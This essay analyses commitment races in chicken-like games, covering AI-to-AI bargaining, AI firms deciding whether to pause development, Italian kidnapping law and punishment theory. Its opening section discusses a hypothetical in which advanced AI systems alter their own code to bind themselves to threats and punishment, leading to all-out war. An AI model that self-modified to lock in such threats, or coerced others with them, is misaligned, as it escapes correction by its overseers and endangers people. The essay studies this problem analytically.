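### Commitment races between AI systems

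Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, worries that advanced AI systems could end up like two drivers who each hurry to throw out the steering wheel first. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to credible threats, unless it has a reputation to protect. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. Among them, whoever commits first can largely control those who commit later, so each wants to commit before it has had much time to think.

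An agent yields to the commitments it knows about when it chooses, so "first" here depends on what each agent has learned by then, not on the date. If A commits on Monday and B commits on Tuesday without having heard about it, A gains nothing from having committed earlier, and they may crash.

In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial general intelligences (AIs with abilities as broad as a human's) each think about game theory for a while and then alter themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. But they define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war.

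The two standards can differ a good deal. Suppose that A can use all of some resource and B can use only half of it, and that each values a share in proportion to the amount of it that it can use. The Nash solution gives them half each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A two-thirds and B one-third, so that each gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to more than the whole resource, even though each asks only for what a respectable theory of fairness gives it. If they had committed to the opposite standards, a sixth of the resource would have been left over.

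One objection is that intelligent systems would see this coming and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would weigh their wish to think longer against the advantage of committing early, and that this advantage would push them to commit sooner than is good for them collectively. They might be less wise then than they would be later. Another objection is that people seldom carry out devastating threats. He answers that an AI system could bind itself by altering its own code, whereas people find lifelong commitments hard to make. He calls his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held" and says he isn't certain the problem is big.

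A reply from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that there is no need to rush to commit. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) The reply considers systems so far apart that they can learn about each other only by simulation. Such a system must commit before it reads the other's commitment, and before its own reasoning requires too much computation for the other to simulate. Neither deadline is urgent, so a system can think for as long as it needs and refuse to look at its opponent until it has finished.

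Both sides could still choose incompatible commitments in this way. The reply addresses this by making the consequences proportionate. Suppose each side commits to taking 51 per cent of a pie and to destroying whatever the other takes above 49 per cent. Each also commits to destroying a further half a point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51. If they take 50 per cent each, the first rule cuts both shares to 49. Each side is then 2 points short, so it destroys 1 point of the other's share. This leaves both sides shorter still, and the second rule continues to apply until the shares settle at 47 per cent.

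With this rule, both sides lose 3 points for every point by which each claim exceeds 50. If both claim 55 per cent, they end up with 35 each, and if both claim 60, they end up with 20. So small disagreements about fairness are survivable, but large ones are still ruinous. Without the second round of destruction, a side could claim 70 per cent at no risk. It would get 70 if the other claimed only 30, and would otherwise still keep the 49 per cent the other allowed it.

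### Whether either side can read the other in time

Kokotajlo and the reply disagree about whether one side can read the other's commitment before its own is final. If B will learn of A's commitment while he can still change course, A gains by committing early and B gains by committing before he learns of it, so they race to commit. If neither can read the other's commitment until both have committed, neither gains by committing early.

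The two sides can still crash. The two systems in Kokotajlo's example committed without knowing about each other, and they would have gone to war even if each had taken a thousand years to decide. More time would have helped only if it had led them to compatible ideas of fairness. The systems face the same choice between committing and waiting, but unlike drivers, who must either stay in the lane or leave it, they can also limit the damage by demanding slightly less.

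In most real conflicts, one side may not see the other's commitment in time. Suppose that B is about to throw out his steering wheel, and r is the chance that he sees A throw out hers first. A's expected payoff is 11r − 10 if she commits and −1 if she gives way, so she should commit only if r is above 9/11, or about 82 per cent. If she thinks she is only slightly more likely than not to be first, she should give way.

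The 2025 reply depends on a system's ability not to look at its opponent. In a note added soon afterwards, on 13 April, the writer concedes that a system might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough to be open to threats, and puts the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent. A second note, three days later, describes a potentially fatal flaw. The solution is supposed to make it useless to turn oneself into "a rock with an ultimatum", an agent with a fixed demand and no ability to respond to anything. But B could make an exception for agents who became rocks without knowing that he would yield to them. He would then avoid fighting those agents without encouraging anyone to become a rock. If others reason as he does, the agents who became rocks without thinking about B will win, and the race may start again. The writer still thinks that proportionate punishment could stop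 small overlaps from becoming disasters.

Being able to predict each other perfectly doesn't help both sides enough either. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2021) had pairs of simple learning programs play the same game repeatedly, with each able to predict how the other would play against it. To stop them from predicting each other's predictions forever, Hutter made each program ignore its opponent at least 1 time in 1,000. After every round, each program adjusted its strategy, taking into account how the change would affect what the other learned.

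The programs learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but in chicken each played to make the other swerve, and this could end with both going straight. These programs were much simpler than the systems Kokotajlo has in mind, and they could revise their strategies after every round. Hutter also considered people who choose a program to play for them. In the prisoner's dilemma, they could reach a good joint outcome more easily than players who chose their own moves. They had no such advantage in chicken, because each person still wanted a program that would make the other's program swerve.

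## Waiting to learn whether the opponent can yield

The longer B keeps going straight, the more likely it is that he cannot swerve. A can respond to this evidence by swerving only if she still has her steering wheel.

### One step of updating

Suppose A starts out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that B is locked. Markers stand at equal distances along the road, and a flexible B has a 50 per cent chance of swerving before the first one. Out of 1,000 opponents like B, 50 are locked, and all of them drive past the first marker. Of the 950 flexible drivers, 475 also drive past it. If B passes the marker, the chance that he is locked therefore rises to 50 in 525, or about 9.5 per cent.

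In symbols, Bayes' rule turns the old estimate q into

q / (q + (1 − q)f),

where f is the chance that a flexible driver would have held firm for this long. If half of the remaining flexible drivers swerve at each later marker, A's estimate rises quickly.

| B is still going straight at | Flexible drivers left out of 950 | Chance that B is locked |
|---|---|---|
| The start | 950 | 5 per cent |
| The first marker | 475 | 9.5 per cent |
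| The second marker | 238 | 17.4 per cent |
| The third marker | 119 | 29.6 per cent |
| The fourth marker | 59 | 45.7 per cent |

At the start, A's estimate of the chance that B cannot swerve is below the 10 per cent threshold for throwing out her wheel. By the second marker it is well above the threshold, although B has only kept driving.

The strength of this evidence depends on f. If 9 flexible drivers in 10 would have held firm up to the first marker, seeing B do so raises A's estimate of the chance that B cannot swerve only from 5 to 5.5 per cent. Early in a long approach, drivers have little reason to swerve, so A learns almost nothing from B's firmness.

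Failing to swerve is much stronger evidence of being locked once A has thrown out her wheel, because a flexible driver who sees this should swerve promptly. If 19 flexible drivers in 20 would do so before the next marker, a driver who hasn't swerved by then has a 51 per cent chance of being locked. But A can no longer steer, so she can't use this information.

To see the value of being able to swerve, suppose A keeps her wheel, drives straight, and swerves just after the fourth marker if B hasn't swerved by then. She wins against 891 of the 1,000 opponents and gets −1 against the other 109, for an average of 0.78. If she threw out the wheel at the start, she would win against all 950 flexible drivers but crash into the 50 locked ones, for an average of 0.45.

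This comparison assumes that B swerves at the same rate whatever A plans to do. But if B can swerve, he is watching A for the same reason she is watching him, and each wants the other to swerve first. If he knew that she always swerved after the fourth marker, he would wait until the fifth.

### Bargaining with someone who may never give in

Game theorists call a contest a war of attrition when both sides lose by waiting and each waits in the hope that the other will give in. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyzes one in which either side may be an obstinate type, a player who never yields, whatever the incentives.

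The idea goes back to a 1982 model by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, in which a monopolist tries to frighten off competitors. Even a very small chance that the monopolist gains from price wars can keep nearly all of them out. When the monopolist is also unsure about a competitor, the two may keep fighting, each hoping that the other will leave.

In Abreu and Gul's model, two people divide something worth 1. An obstinate bargainer always demands the same share, accepts that share or more, and rejects anything less. A flexible bargainer can make the same demand and later give it up. Abreu and Gul show that when both sides can make offers frequently, a bargainer who reveals that she is flexible gives in almost at once. In effect, a flexible bargainer therefore chooses at each moment between insisting on her demand and accepting the other side's terms.

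In Abreu and Gul's model, it stops mattering who makes the offers and how much time passes between them once offers are frequent. In the lecture notes *Bargaining and Reputation*, Levin (2006) contrasts this with earlier bargaining models, where these details mattered a great deal.

### How fast each side gives in

A demands a share *m* and B demands a share *n*, with *m* + *n* greater than 1, so they can't both get what they want. A discounts the future at a rate *r*, so a short delay *dt* reduces the value of any share by a fraction *r dt*.

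If A gives in now, she gets 1 − n. If she waits a moment longer, the delay loses her r(1 − n)dt. But B may give in during that moment. If he does so at a rate λ, the chance is λ dt, and A then gets m instead of 1 − n, a gain of m + n − 1. She is indifferent between waiting and giving in when

λ(m + n − 1) = r(1 − n), so λ = r(1 − n) / (m + n − 1).

B has to give in at exactly this rate. If he were more likely to give in, a flexible A would rather wait, and B would gain nothing by holding out against her. If he were less likely to give in, she would do so immediately, and he would do better to wait.

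Suppose both demand 0.6, both discount at 0.1, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being obstinate. Then λ = 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2. If A holds out, the chance that B hasn't given in by time t is e^(−0.2t). Only flexible bargainers give in, so if B is still holding out at time t, the chance that B is obstinate is 0.05 × e^(0.2t).

| Time | Chance that B would have given in | Chance that he is obstinate if he hasn't |
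|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 per cent |
| 5 | 63 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 10 | 86 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 15 | 95 per cent | 100 per cent |

After about 15 units of time, or ln(20)/0.2, every flexible bargainer has given in. If both sides are still insisting, both are obstinate and will never agree. The probability of this is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent.

Most stand-offs are much shorter because either side can end one, and half are over within 1.7 units of time. Even so, a flexible bargainer gets only 0.4 on average, the same as if she had accepted B's terms at the start. An immediate equal split would have given her 0.5.

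At time 10, A thinks there is a 37 per cent chance that B will never give in, but she is still willing to wait. She loses only a little by waiting slightly longer, and the rate at which the remaining flexible Bs give in rises from 0.21 at the start to 0.32 by time 10 and 1.1 by time 14. A driver who throws out her wheel can't swerve later if her first estimate was wrong, so she can accept only a much smaller chance that B will never give in.

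### Which side is weaker

In this example the bargainers are evenly matched. If they aren't, Abreu and Gul find that one of them may give in at the very start.

They argue that the last flexible A and the last flexible B must give in at the same time. Suppose instead that every flexible A gave in by some point, while a flexible B might still be holding out. If A was still holding out after that point, B would know that she was obstinate, and if he was flexible he would give in at once. A flexible A could foresee this, so just before that point she would wait for B to give in rather than give in herself. This contradicts the assumption that every flexible A had given in by then.

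If the chance that B is obstinate is only 1 per cent, while A's is still 5 per cent, B's flexible types would take 23 units of time to disappear at the rate of 0.2, compared with 15 for A's. For both to disappear at the same time, B has to give in immediately 80 per cent of the time. A's average payoff is then 0.56, while a flexible B still gets 0.4.

With these equal rates, only the ratio between the two chances matters. B would also give in immediately 80 per cent of the time if the chances were 0.05 per cent for A and 0.01 per cent for B. Nobody could measure such small chances or be sure which was larger. Abreu and Gul criticize earlier theory for letting slight impatience determine the whole outcome, and they admit that their own use of slight irrationality is open to a similar objection. They reply that a small initial chance of obstinacy can become large once a player has watched the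 other hold firm.

A larger demand also makes a bargainer weaker. Suppose both are again obstinate with a 5 per cent chance, but A demands 0.7 while B still demands 0.6. B now loses less by waiting, so A needs to give in at a rate of only 0.1 to keep him indifferent between waiting and giving in. The chance that she is flexible would then fall more slowly than the chance that B is, so she compensates by giving in immediately 53 per cent of the time. Her average payoff stays at 0.4, while a flexible B's rises to 0.46.

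Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as obstinate types become very rare. In the example with demands of 0.7 and 0.6, cutting the chance of obstinacy from 5 per cent to 1 in 10,000 raises the chance that A gives in immediately to 90 per cent. If the possible obstinate types also cover a wide range of demands, the shares become inversely proportional to the bargainers' discount rates, so someone who is twice as impatient gets a third and the other two-thirds. An exception is two identical bargainers who can demand only 0.6, who still average 0.4 each however rare obstinacy is.

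### A stand-off that may end in a crash

Bargainers lose by waiting because the prize shrinks. Drivers lose by waiting because they may crash, and this changes what a stand-off does to them. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a crash in each second that neither driver yields, a slow version of Schelling's die. If B yields, A gets 1 instead of −1, a gain of 2. If they crash, she gets −10 instead of −1, a loss of 9. She is indifferent when

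2λ = 9 × 1 per cent, so λ = 4.5 per cent a second.

If both drivers are flexible, each yields at a rate of 4.5 per cent a second, and a crash happens at a rate of 1 per cent a second. One stand-off in ten therefore ends in a crash, and each driver's average payoff is −1, the same as if she had swerved at once. Adding a 5 per cent chance that each driver is obstinate raises the crash rate only to 10.1 per cent, because two obstinate drivers rarely meet. Any flexible driver will have yielded by 67 seconds, so two drivers still facing each other after that are both obstinate and will eventually crash.

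Lowering the chance of a crash each second doesn't reduce the number of crashes. If the chance falls to half a per cent a second, the drivers yield half as fast and stay in danger twice as long. Making the crash worse does reduce the number, as in the original game's mixed equilibrium. If the loss is 100 instead of 10, the drivers yield eleven times as fast, and only about 1 stand-off in 100 ends in a crash.

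Unlike this stand-off, two cars on a road have a last moment for swerving, so A can't go on waiting to learn about B.

### Obstinate players in the laboratory

Abreu and Gul's theory requires people to copy an obstinate opponent's demand, work out how fast to give in, and update their estimates correctly while they wait. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) tested how people behave in a laboratory version of the model, with obstinate types built into the game.

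The participants copied the obstinate types, as the theory predicts. But Embrey and colleagues also found what they call complementary types, people who open with a demand compatible with the obstinate type's. In the example above, such a person would ask for 0.4 when facing someone who might insist on 0.6.

Embrey and colleagues describe their data as qualitatively consistent with the theory. The data are good evidence that a few stubborn players lead others to act stubbornly, but much weaker support for an exact figure, such as a rate of 0.2 or a deadline of 15. The complementary types also matter to a driver, because they would swerve early without any reason to think their opponent was locked. If A ignores them, she will set f too high and learn too little from B's firmness.

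### Firms that must both stop

So far, evidence that B is locked has been a reason for A to yield. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a contest where the same evidence has the opposite effect. Its example is the race between companies developing advanced AI. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

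In the model, two firms advance their technologies at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. A firm's profits grow with its own technology and shrink as its rival's improves. As long as either firm continues, there is a risk of a disaster that ends all profits for both. This risk depends only on the more advanced technology, so, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, it doesn't matter whether the other firm is close behind. Once both have stopped, the risk is gone and they keep the profits from what they have built.

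If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, the race ends at a limited level of technology in every equilibrium. A firm that stops at that level knows its rival will see this and stop too.

With slower detection, a firm that stops first falls behind while the risk continues, so each firm would rather stop second and the race is again a war of attrition. Fudenberg and Koh assume that news of a stop arrives at random at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. In their main numerical example, the firms can race forever if the average delay is longer than 15 units of time. If the average delay is shorter, the race eventually ends in every equilibrium.

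A more dangerous technology makes it easier for the firms to stop. In the example, disaster occurs at a rate of 1 per unit of time while the race continues. If that rate were 0.6, the firms could get stuck racing whenever the average delay was longer than 7 units.

### Two thresholds of trust

Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that the rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. Each firm is independently rational with probability p. The values of a firm's possible plans, in multiples of its current rate of profit, are as follows for a detection rate of 0.5 (an average delay of 2 units).

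| The firm's plan | If the rival is rational | If the rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at a moment when rational firms all stop | 10 | 0.74 |
| Let that moment pass, and stop once the rival's stop is confirmed | 5.45 | 1.18 |
| Stop first, and hope that the rival notices and follows | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Race forever beside a rival that also races | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Suppose first that both firms expect rational firms to stop at a particular moment. A firm could stop then, or it could wait for confirmation that its rival has stopped. If the rival is rational, waiting loses 4.55, because the firm keeps the risk alive until the news arrives. If the rival never stops, waiting saves 0.44, because the firm doesn't fall behind for nothing. Stopping is better if

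p / (1 − p) is at least 0.44 / 4.55, or about 0.096.

The left-hand side is the odds that the rival is rational. Odds of 0.096 correspond to a probability of about 9 per cent.

If the firms do not stop at the same moment, one has to stop first. Compared with racing forever, the firm that stops first gains 2.07 if its rival is rational and loses the same 0.44 if its rival never stops. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile only if the odds that the rival is rational are at least 0.44 / 2.07, or about 0.211, which is a probability of about 17 per cent.

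Fudenberg and Koh prove that, below 9 per cent, no rational firm stops in any equilibrium, so disaster is certain. Their proof considers a firm that has heard nothing. Its rival may never stop, may be rational and still racing, or may have stopped without the news having arrived. Averaged over these three possibilities, waiting for news is always better than stopping.

When p is between 9 and 17 per cent, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Suppose p is 12 per cent. If both expect rational firms to stop now, stopping is worth 1.85 on average, compared with 1.69 for waiting for confirmation, so they stop. If both expect the race to continue, stopping first is worth 1.04, compared with 1.18 for racing, so they race.

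When p is above 17 per cent, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Two rational firms may still fail to stop because each is waiting for the other, but the chance of this is at most (0.211/odds)², where the odds are p/(1 − p). If p is 50 per cent, the odds are 1 and the chance is at most 4.4 per cent.

These thresholds show when stopping is worth trying, but stopping may still be very unlikely to prevent the disaster. The race ends safely only if both firms are rational. When p is 17 per cent, both are rational about 3 times in 100, so disaster follows at least 97 times in 100 even if every rational firm stops immediately. When p is 50 per cent, disaster still follows at least three-quarters of the time. A rational firm stops at such poor odds because safety is worth 10 and the race only 1.18.

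Continued racing is evidence of a crazy type only if a rational firm would have stopped. In the equilibrium where nobody stops, a rational rival races just as a crazy one does, so f is 1 and a firm learns nothing about its rival's type even after watching it for years. When rational firms do stop at a known moment, racing long after that moment is strong evidence that the rival will never stop. A firm that has already stopped gets this evidence too late to act on it, as does a driver who has already thrown out her steering wheel.

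### The double effect of faster monitoring

Firms do not always coordinate better when they find out sooner what their rivals are doing. Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival will notice and follow sooner, so the upper threshold falls. But a firm that would rather wait for confirmation also gets its answer sooner, which makes waiting more attractive and raises the lower threshold.

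Suppose the odds that the rival is rational are 0.09, a probability of just over 8 per cent. With an average delay of 2.5 units, stopping at a shared moment is worth 1.51 and waiting for confirmation is worth 1.49, so the firms can stop together. If the average delay falls to 1 unit, waiting is worth 1.65, and neither firm will stop until it knows the other has, so both continue to disaster.

Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.56 units. Even then the improvement may be small, because Fudenberg and Koh's bound allows two rational firms to race forever up to 90 per cent of the time when the delay is half a unit. The bound falls to 30 per cent with instant detection. If p is below about 5 per cent, no improvement in detection will make rational firms stop.

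These figures come from a single set of illustrative parameters, and nobody has measured these quantities for real firms. The two opposing effects are more credible than the exact points where one overtakes the other. The effects also depend on doubt about whether the rival is rational, since faster monitoring helps in the model when both firms are sure that both are rational.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines a related delay, between when an AI firm develops a capability privately and when it releases it. A longer delay makes breaking an agreement to pace development more attractive, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. This supports the more familiar argument for openness, but it concerns firms tempted to break an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster monitoring does harm because firms that would gladly stop each want to see the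 other stop first.

### One swerve or two stops

Fudenberg and Koh's example differs from chicken, as its values show. In this simplified version, each firm stops either now or never.

| | Rival stops | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm stops** | 10, 10 | 0.74, 1.67 |
| **Firm never stops** | 1.67, 0.74 | 1.18, 1.18 |

Each firm does best to do the same as its rival, whereas each driver in chicken does best to do the opposite.

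In chicken, one swerve is enough to prevent the crash, so if A learns that B is locked, she can still prevent it and gains 9 points by swerving. In the race, the disaster is prevented only if both firms stop. A firm that learns its rival will never stop can't prevent it, and stopping alone lowers the firm's value from 1.18 to 0.74. A driver should therefore yield to an opponent who can't, but a firm that cares only about its own profits should not.

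Doubt about the other side makes an irreversible move less attractive in both games. It gives the driver a reason to keep the option of swerving, because her irreversible move is to throw out her wheel, but it gives the firm a reason to keep racing, because its irreversible move is to stop. The firm can also accept far more doubt. The driver should throw out her wheel only if the chance that B is locked is no more than 10 per cent. At a shared moment for stopping, the firm should stop even if there is a 90 per cent chance that its rival never will, because it risks 0.44 to gain 4.55.

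A firm that could restart would risk less by stopping, because it could wait to see whether its rival stopped too and resume if it didn't. Fudenberg and Koh leave this case for later work and note that the firms would then face a different problem, which is how to keep each other from restarting.

Some dangers fall between the two games. If each firm's work contributes half of the risk, a firm that stops alone cuts the rate of disaster from 1 to 0.5. With the other numbers unchanged, stopping beside a rival that never stops is worth 1.18, the same as racing. If the firm's own work contributed more than half, it would do better to stop alone, and a locked rival would again be a reason to yield.

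## Pretended inability and the cost of resisting it

If A always swerves for a driver who can't, other drivers have a reason to lose their steering. B gets 1 if his steering has failed and A, knowing this, swerves, but 0 if his steering works and they both swerve. He therefore gains a point by being unable to swerve or by falsely persuading A that he is.

### Inability as protection

There is no point in threatening someone if you know that he can't comply. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling lists ways to become unable to comply. A man facing extortion could drug himself, hide somewhere remote, arrange for a court to impound his money, or break the hand he uses to sign cheques. Schelling had heard that patients in mental hospitals often cultivate a careless attitude to injury, or an inability to hear or understand, which makes them harder to discipline. People can fake such disabilities,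 but Schelling thinks real ignorance or obstinacy may work best because it is more convincing.

Some institutions protect people by making them unable to do certain things. A time lock on a bank vault stops the staff from opening it for a robber. The secret ballot stops a voter from proving how she voted, so nobody can usefully bribe or threaten her. Schelling stresses that the secrecy has to be compulsory. If a voter could choose to show her ballot, someone could force her to.

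This protection works only if the other side knows about it in time. Schelling points out that someone who wrongly believes his threat was received may feel obliged to carry it out, and both sides then suffer. He therefore advises soldiers facing a riot to avoid eye contact and ignore jeers, so that the crowd can see its threats aren't reaching them. Being out of town when a messenger arrives with a threat doesn't help if the sender has already committed himself to it. In chicken, B's broken steering helps him only if A learns of it before she throws out her own wheel.

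Schelling applies the idea to kidnapping in a footnote. A kidnapper needs someone to pay him, so Schelling suggests that a law immediately confining the victim's friends and relatives, though "perhaps impractical", might make kidnapping unprofitable.

### Italy's freeze on ransom money

Italy later tried a milder version with a law of 15 March 1991, which provided for freezing the assets of kidnap victims and their immediate families. According to *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012), the authorities could already freeze assets at their discretion, and the law made this compulsory and restricted the use of insurance.

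Kidnapping almost disappeared, but most of the fall came before the law. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, count 511 kidnappings for ransom in Italy from 1974 to 1984 (about 46 a year) and 102 from 1985 to 1994 (about 10 a year). Many people credit the freeze, or the drugs trade's growing appeal to the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia. Barbieri and Mete treat both as partial explanations and give more weight to electoral pressure on politicians and the behaviour of the police forces.

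One of their cases shows what can happen when the freeze comes after the kidnapping. The 'Ndrangheta seized Cesare Casella in Pavia in January 1988. His family paid a billion lire that August, and the kidnappers asked for more. A magistrate, Vincenzo Calia, then froze the relatives' bank accounts, although no law yet required it. The kidnappers kept Casella and went on negotiating, at one point demanding five billion. He freed himself in January 1990. When the accounts were frozen, the kidnappers already had a hostage and had seen the family raise a large sum, so they had good reason to think they could get more money.

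Detotto and his colleagues studied 134 victims in Sardinia who survived kidnappings between 1960 and 2010. Only about 17 of the kidnappings came after the compulsory freeze, and these lasted either a few days at most or about 200 days on average. The researchers suggest that the law encouraged "express" kidnappings, which end before the authorities can act, and prolonged others because families needed time to get round it. A family could do so by keeping the crime secret or by asking a friend or business acquaintance to collect the money.

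The statistical evidence for this is weak. The law had no significant effect on duration in their main analysis. When they allowed for a long-term rise in duration, a kidnapping under the law was about three times as likely to end on any given day. They also report a significant increase in express kidnappings, but their estimate is practically zero, so the model was probably unreliable with so few cases. They left out the 28 victims who died, so their figures can't show whether the freeze made killings more likely. Across Italy, Barbieri and Mete found no marked change in the death rate over time, apart from a brief rise in 1989.

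So the evidence doesn't show how many kidnappings the law prevented, but it does suggest why the effect might be limited. A family with frozen accounts could still raise a ransom from rich friends, just as a driver with a spare steering wheel under the seat could still swerve, and kidnappers could work this out.

### Punishing people who could not have obeyed

The freeze makes things harder for a family already facing a kidnapper, in the hope of protecting other families later. Philosophers of law have debated a similar trade-off in punishment.

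In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham argued that punishment is itself an evil, justified only if it prevents a greater one. He concluded that it is pointless to punish people the threat of punishment couldn't have influenced. His examples include people who couldn't have known the law, infants, the insane, and a man whose hand someone else pushes. These people closely resemble the drivers who can't respond to a commitment because they can't see it, understand it, control themselves or turn.

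H. L. A. Hart, professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, called this argument a "spectacular non sequitur" in his *Prolegomenon to the Principles of Punishment* (1959). Bentham had shown, at most, that the threat doesn't work on these people. Punishing them might still make others more likely to obey. In particular, it might deter a sane person who plans to commit a crime and then pretend to be insane, because the pretence would no longer help him.

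Hart thought courts should excuse the insane out of fairness, since people should be punished only if they had the capacity and a fair chance to obey. He argued against Bentham that usefulness alone doesn't guarantee this excuse.

A driver who sometimes refuses to yield to locked opponents relies on the deterrent effect that Hart described. But a court can spend weeks deciding whether a defendant is really insane, whereas A has a few seconds. She also shares the punishment, since she can inflict it only by crashing into B.

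### Refusing to yield 1 time in 11

Suppose that A meets many drivers, and that those who can steer know her policy. If they keep their wheels, both drivers swerve and get 0. If A goes straight against locked opponents with chance x, someone who throws out his wheel averages

(1 − x) × 1 + x × (−10) = 1 − 11x.

Commitment stops being profitable once x reaches 1/11, so A can yield 10 times in 11 when an opponent commits and still leave the opponent with nothing to gain from committing.

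But if she can't tell why an opponent is locked, she has to treat helpless drivers the same way. Against each of them she has a 1 in 11 chance (about 9 per cent) of a crash, which would leave her 9 points worse off than swerving. Her expected loss is 9/11 of a point, or about 0.82.

In return, she gets 0 instead of −1 against every would-be committer whom the policy deters. If it deters all of them, it raises her total payoff when there would otherwise be more than 0.82 committers for each helpless driver. Suppose 1,000 drivers include 20 who are helpless and 40 who would commit if they expected her to yield. If she always yields, she loses 60 points and never crashes. If the policy deters all 40, she loses 36 points and crashes 1.8 times on average.

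If some drivers commit anyway, she loses a further 0.82 against each of them, and the policy becomes much harder to justify.

| Would-be committers deterred | Number needed for each helpless driver |
|---|---|
| All | More than 0.82 |
| Three in four | More than 1.5 |
| Half | More than 9 |
| 45 per cent or fewer | No number is enough |

A worse crash hardly changes the policy's expected loss, because A needs to go straight less often. If the crash payoff is −100, she needs to go straight only 1 time in 101, and her expected loss against a helpless driver is 0.98.

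These figures count only A's payoffs. Deterring a committer gives her a point and takes a point from him, so their combined payoff doesn't change. But her policy makes a helpless driver lose a full point on average, in addition to the 0.82 she loses. The policy therefore lowers the two drivers' combined payoff, unless it also prevents crashes between people who would both have committed. Refusing to reward committers could still be fair, but it harms helpless drivers who have done nothing wrong.

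The policy is also hard to carry out. Once it has deterred every would-be committer, any locked opponent A still meets is helpless. If she goes straight, she cannot deter him and she risks her life. Her plan is therefore not subgame perfect, and neither was B's announcement that he would go straight whatever A did. She needs some way to bind herself to the policy, or a reputation worth protecting.

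Like a partial commitment, a reputation for resisting 1 time in 11 is hard to establish. Even if she follows the policy, she has a 39 per cent chance of yielding to all of her first ten locked opponents. The clearest evidence that she doesn't always yield would be a crash, which she might not survive.

### Opponents who are only pretending

A driver who has thrown out his wheel can't save himself if A resists. One who only pretends that his steering has failed can still swerve when he sees her coming, so he risks less. If he has enough time to swerve, he gets 1 when she yields and −1 when she doesn't, for an average of 1 − 2x if she goes straight with probability x. To make pretending unprofitable, A has to go straight half the time instead of 1 time in 11. Against a driver who really is helpless, that gives her an expected loss of 4.5 and an even chance of a crash.

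Here A does have a reason to resist in the moment, because calling a bluff gets her 1 instead of −1. If h is the share of apparently helpless drivers who really are helpless, she gets 1 − 11h on average by going straight and −1 by swerving. She is indifferent when h is 2/11, or 4.5 pretenders for every helpless driver.

This gives an equilibrium in which some drivers pretend to be helpless and A refuses to yield to half of those who appear unable to swerve. If 2 per cent of drivers are helpless, another 9 per cent pretend to be, and 1 game in 100 ends in a crash. Every crash involves a driver whose steering really has failed. Without the pretenders, A would yield to all the helpless drivers and nobody would crash.

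### The case for giving in most of the time

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a post by Mikhail Samin on the discussion site LessWrong, defends probabilistic resistance as a general rule. Its main example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, with rejection leaving both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks an equal split is fair. If she rejected every smaller offer, she would get nothing from a proposer who honestly disagreed about what was fair.

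In the alternative, which comes from a work of fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, the responder accepts an offer of $4 with probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 if she accepts, so he averages slightly less than $5 and would have done better to offer an equal split. She still gets $4 most of the time. If he offers $1, she accepts with probability slightly below 5/9.

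Samin uses the same method in chicken. In his version, a driver gets 5 for winning, −1 for swerving alone, 0 if both swerve and −100 for a crash. He considers it fair to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth an average of 2 to each driver. Against an opponent who has committed to going straight, he would swerve 97 per cent of the time. The opponent then averages 1.85, slightly less than he would have got from the coin toss. But if the opponent is unable to swerve, Samin loses an average of 2.97 compared with always swerving. He gains 3 each time the policy leads a would-be committer to agree to the coin toss instead. With these payoffs, the policy is worthwhile only if there are at least about as many deterred committers as helpless drivers.

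The rule also assumes that an opponent can't try something else after meeting resistance. In the comments on Samin's post, readers point out that a proposer could first ask for $9 and, if the responder refuses, offer an equal split. If the responder accepts the first offer half the time, the proposer averages $7. Samin answers that the responder should reject the first offer from anyone who might improve it, explain the rule, and apply it only to a final offer. In chicken, the pretender can also change his move, by swerving when he is resisted, but there may be no time to explain the rule to him.

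### Choosing the policy before knowing the opponent

Samin presents his rule as one for agents that follow logical decision theory. Roughly, such agents choose the way of making decisions that gives the best results when others can predict it, rather than the action that is best now. An important part of the theory is updateless choice, which means choosing a policy before learning the facts and keeping to it afterwards.

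An ordinary A makes her decision after she sees a locked driver coming, so she swerves. Anyone who can predict this has a reason to commit against her. An updateless A decides as if she didn't yet know whom she would meet. If she expects 40 would-be committers and 20 helpless drivers, resisting 1 time in 11 is the better policy, and she follows it even when a driver is heading towards her.

A driver who commits deliberately has to predict A's response before he throws out his wheel, so her willingness to resist affects whether she ever meets him in that state. A helpless driver has made no such prediction. When A resists him, she is following through on a policy that was worthwhile only because it could deter drivers who commit deliberately.

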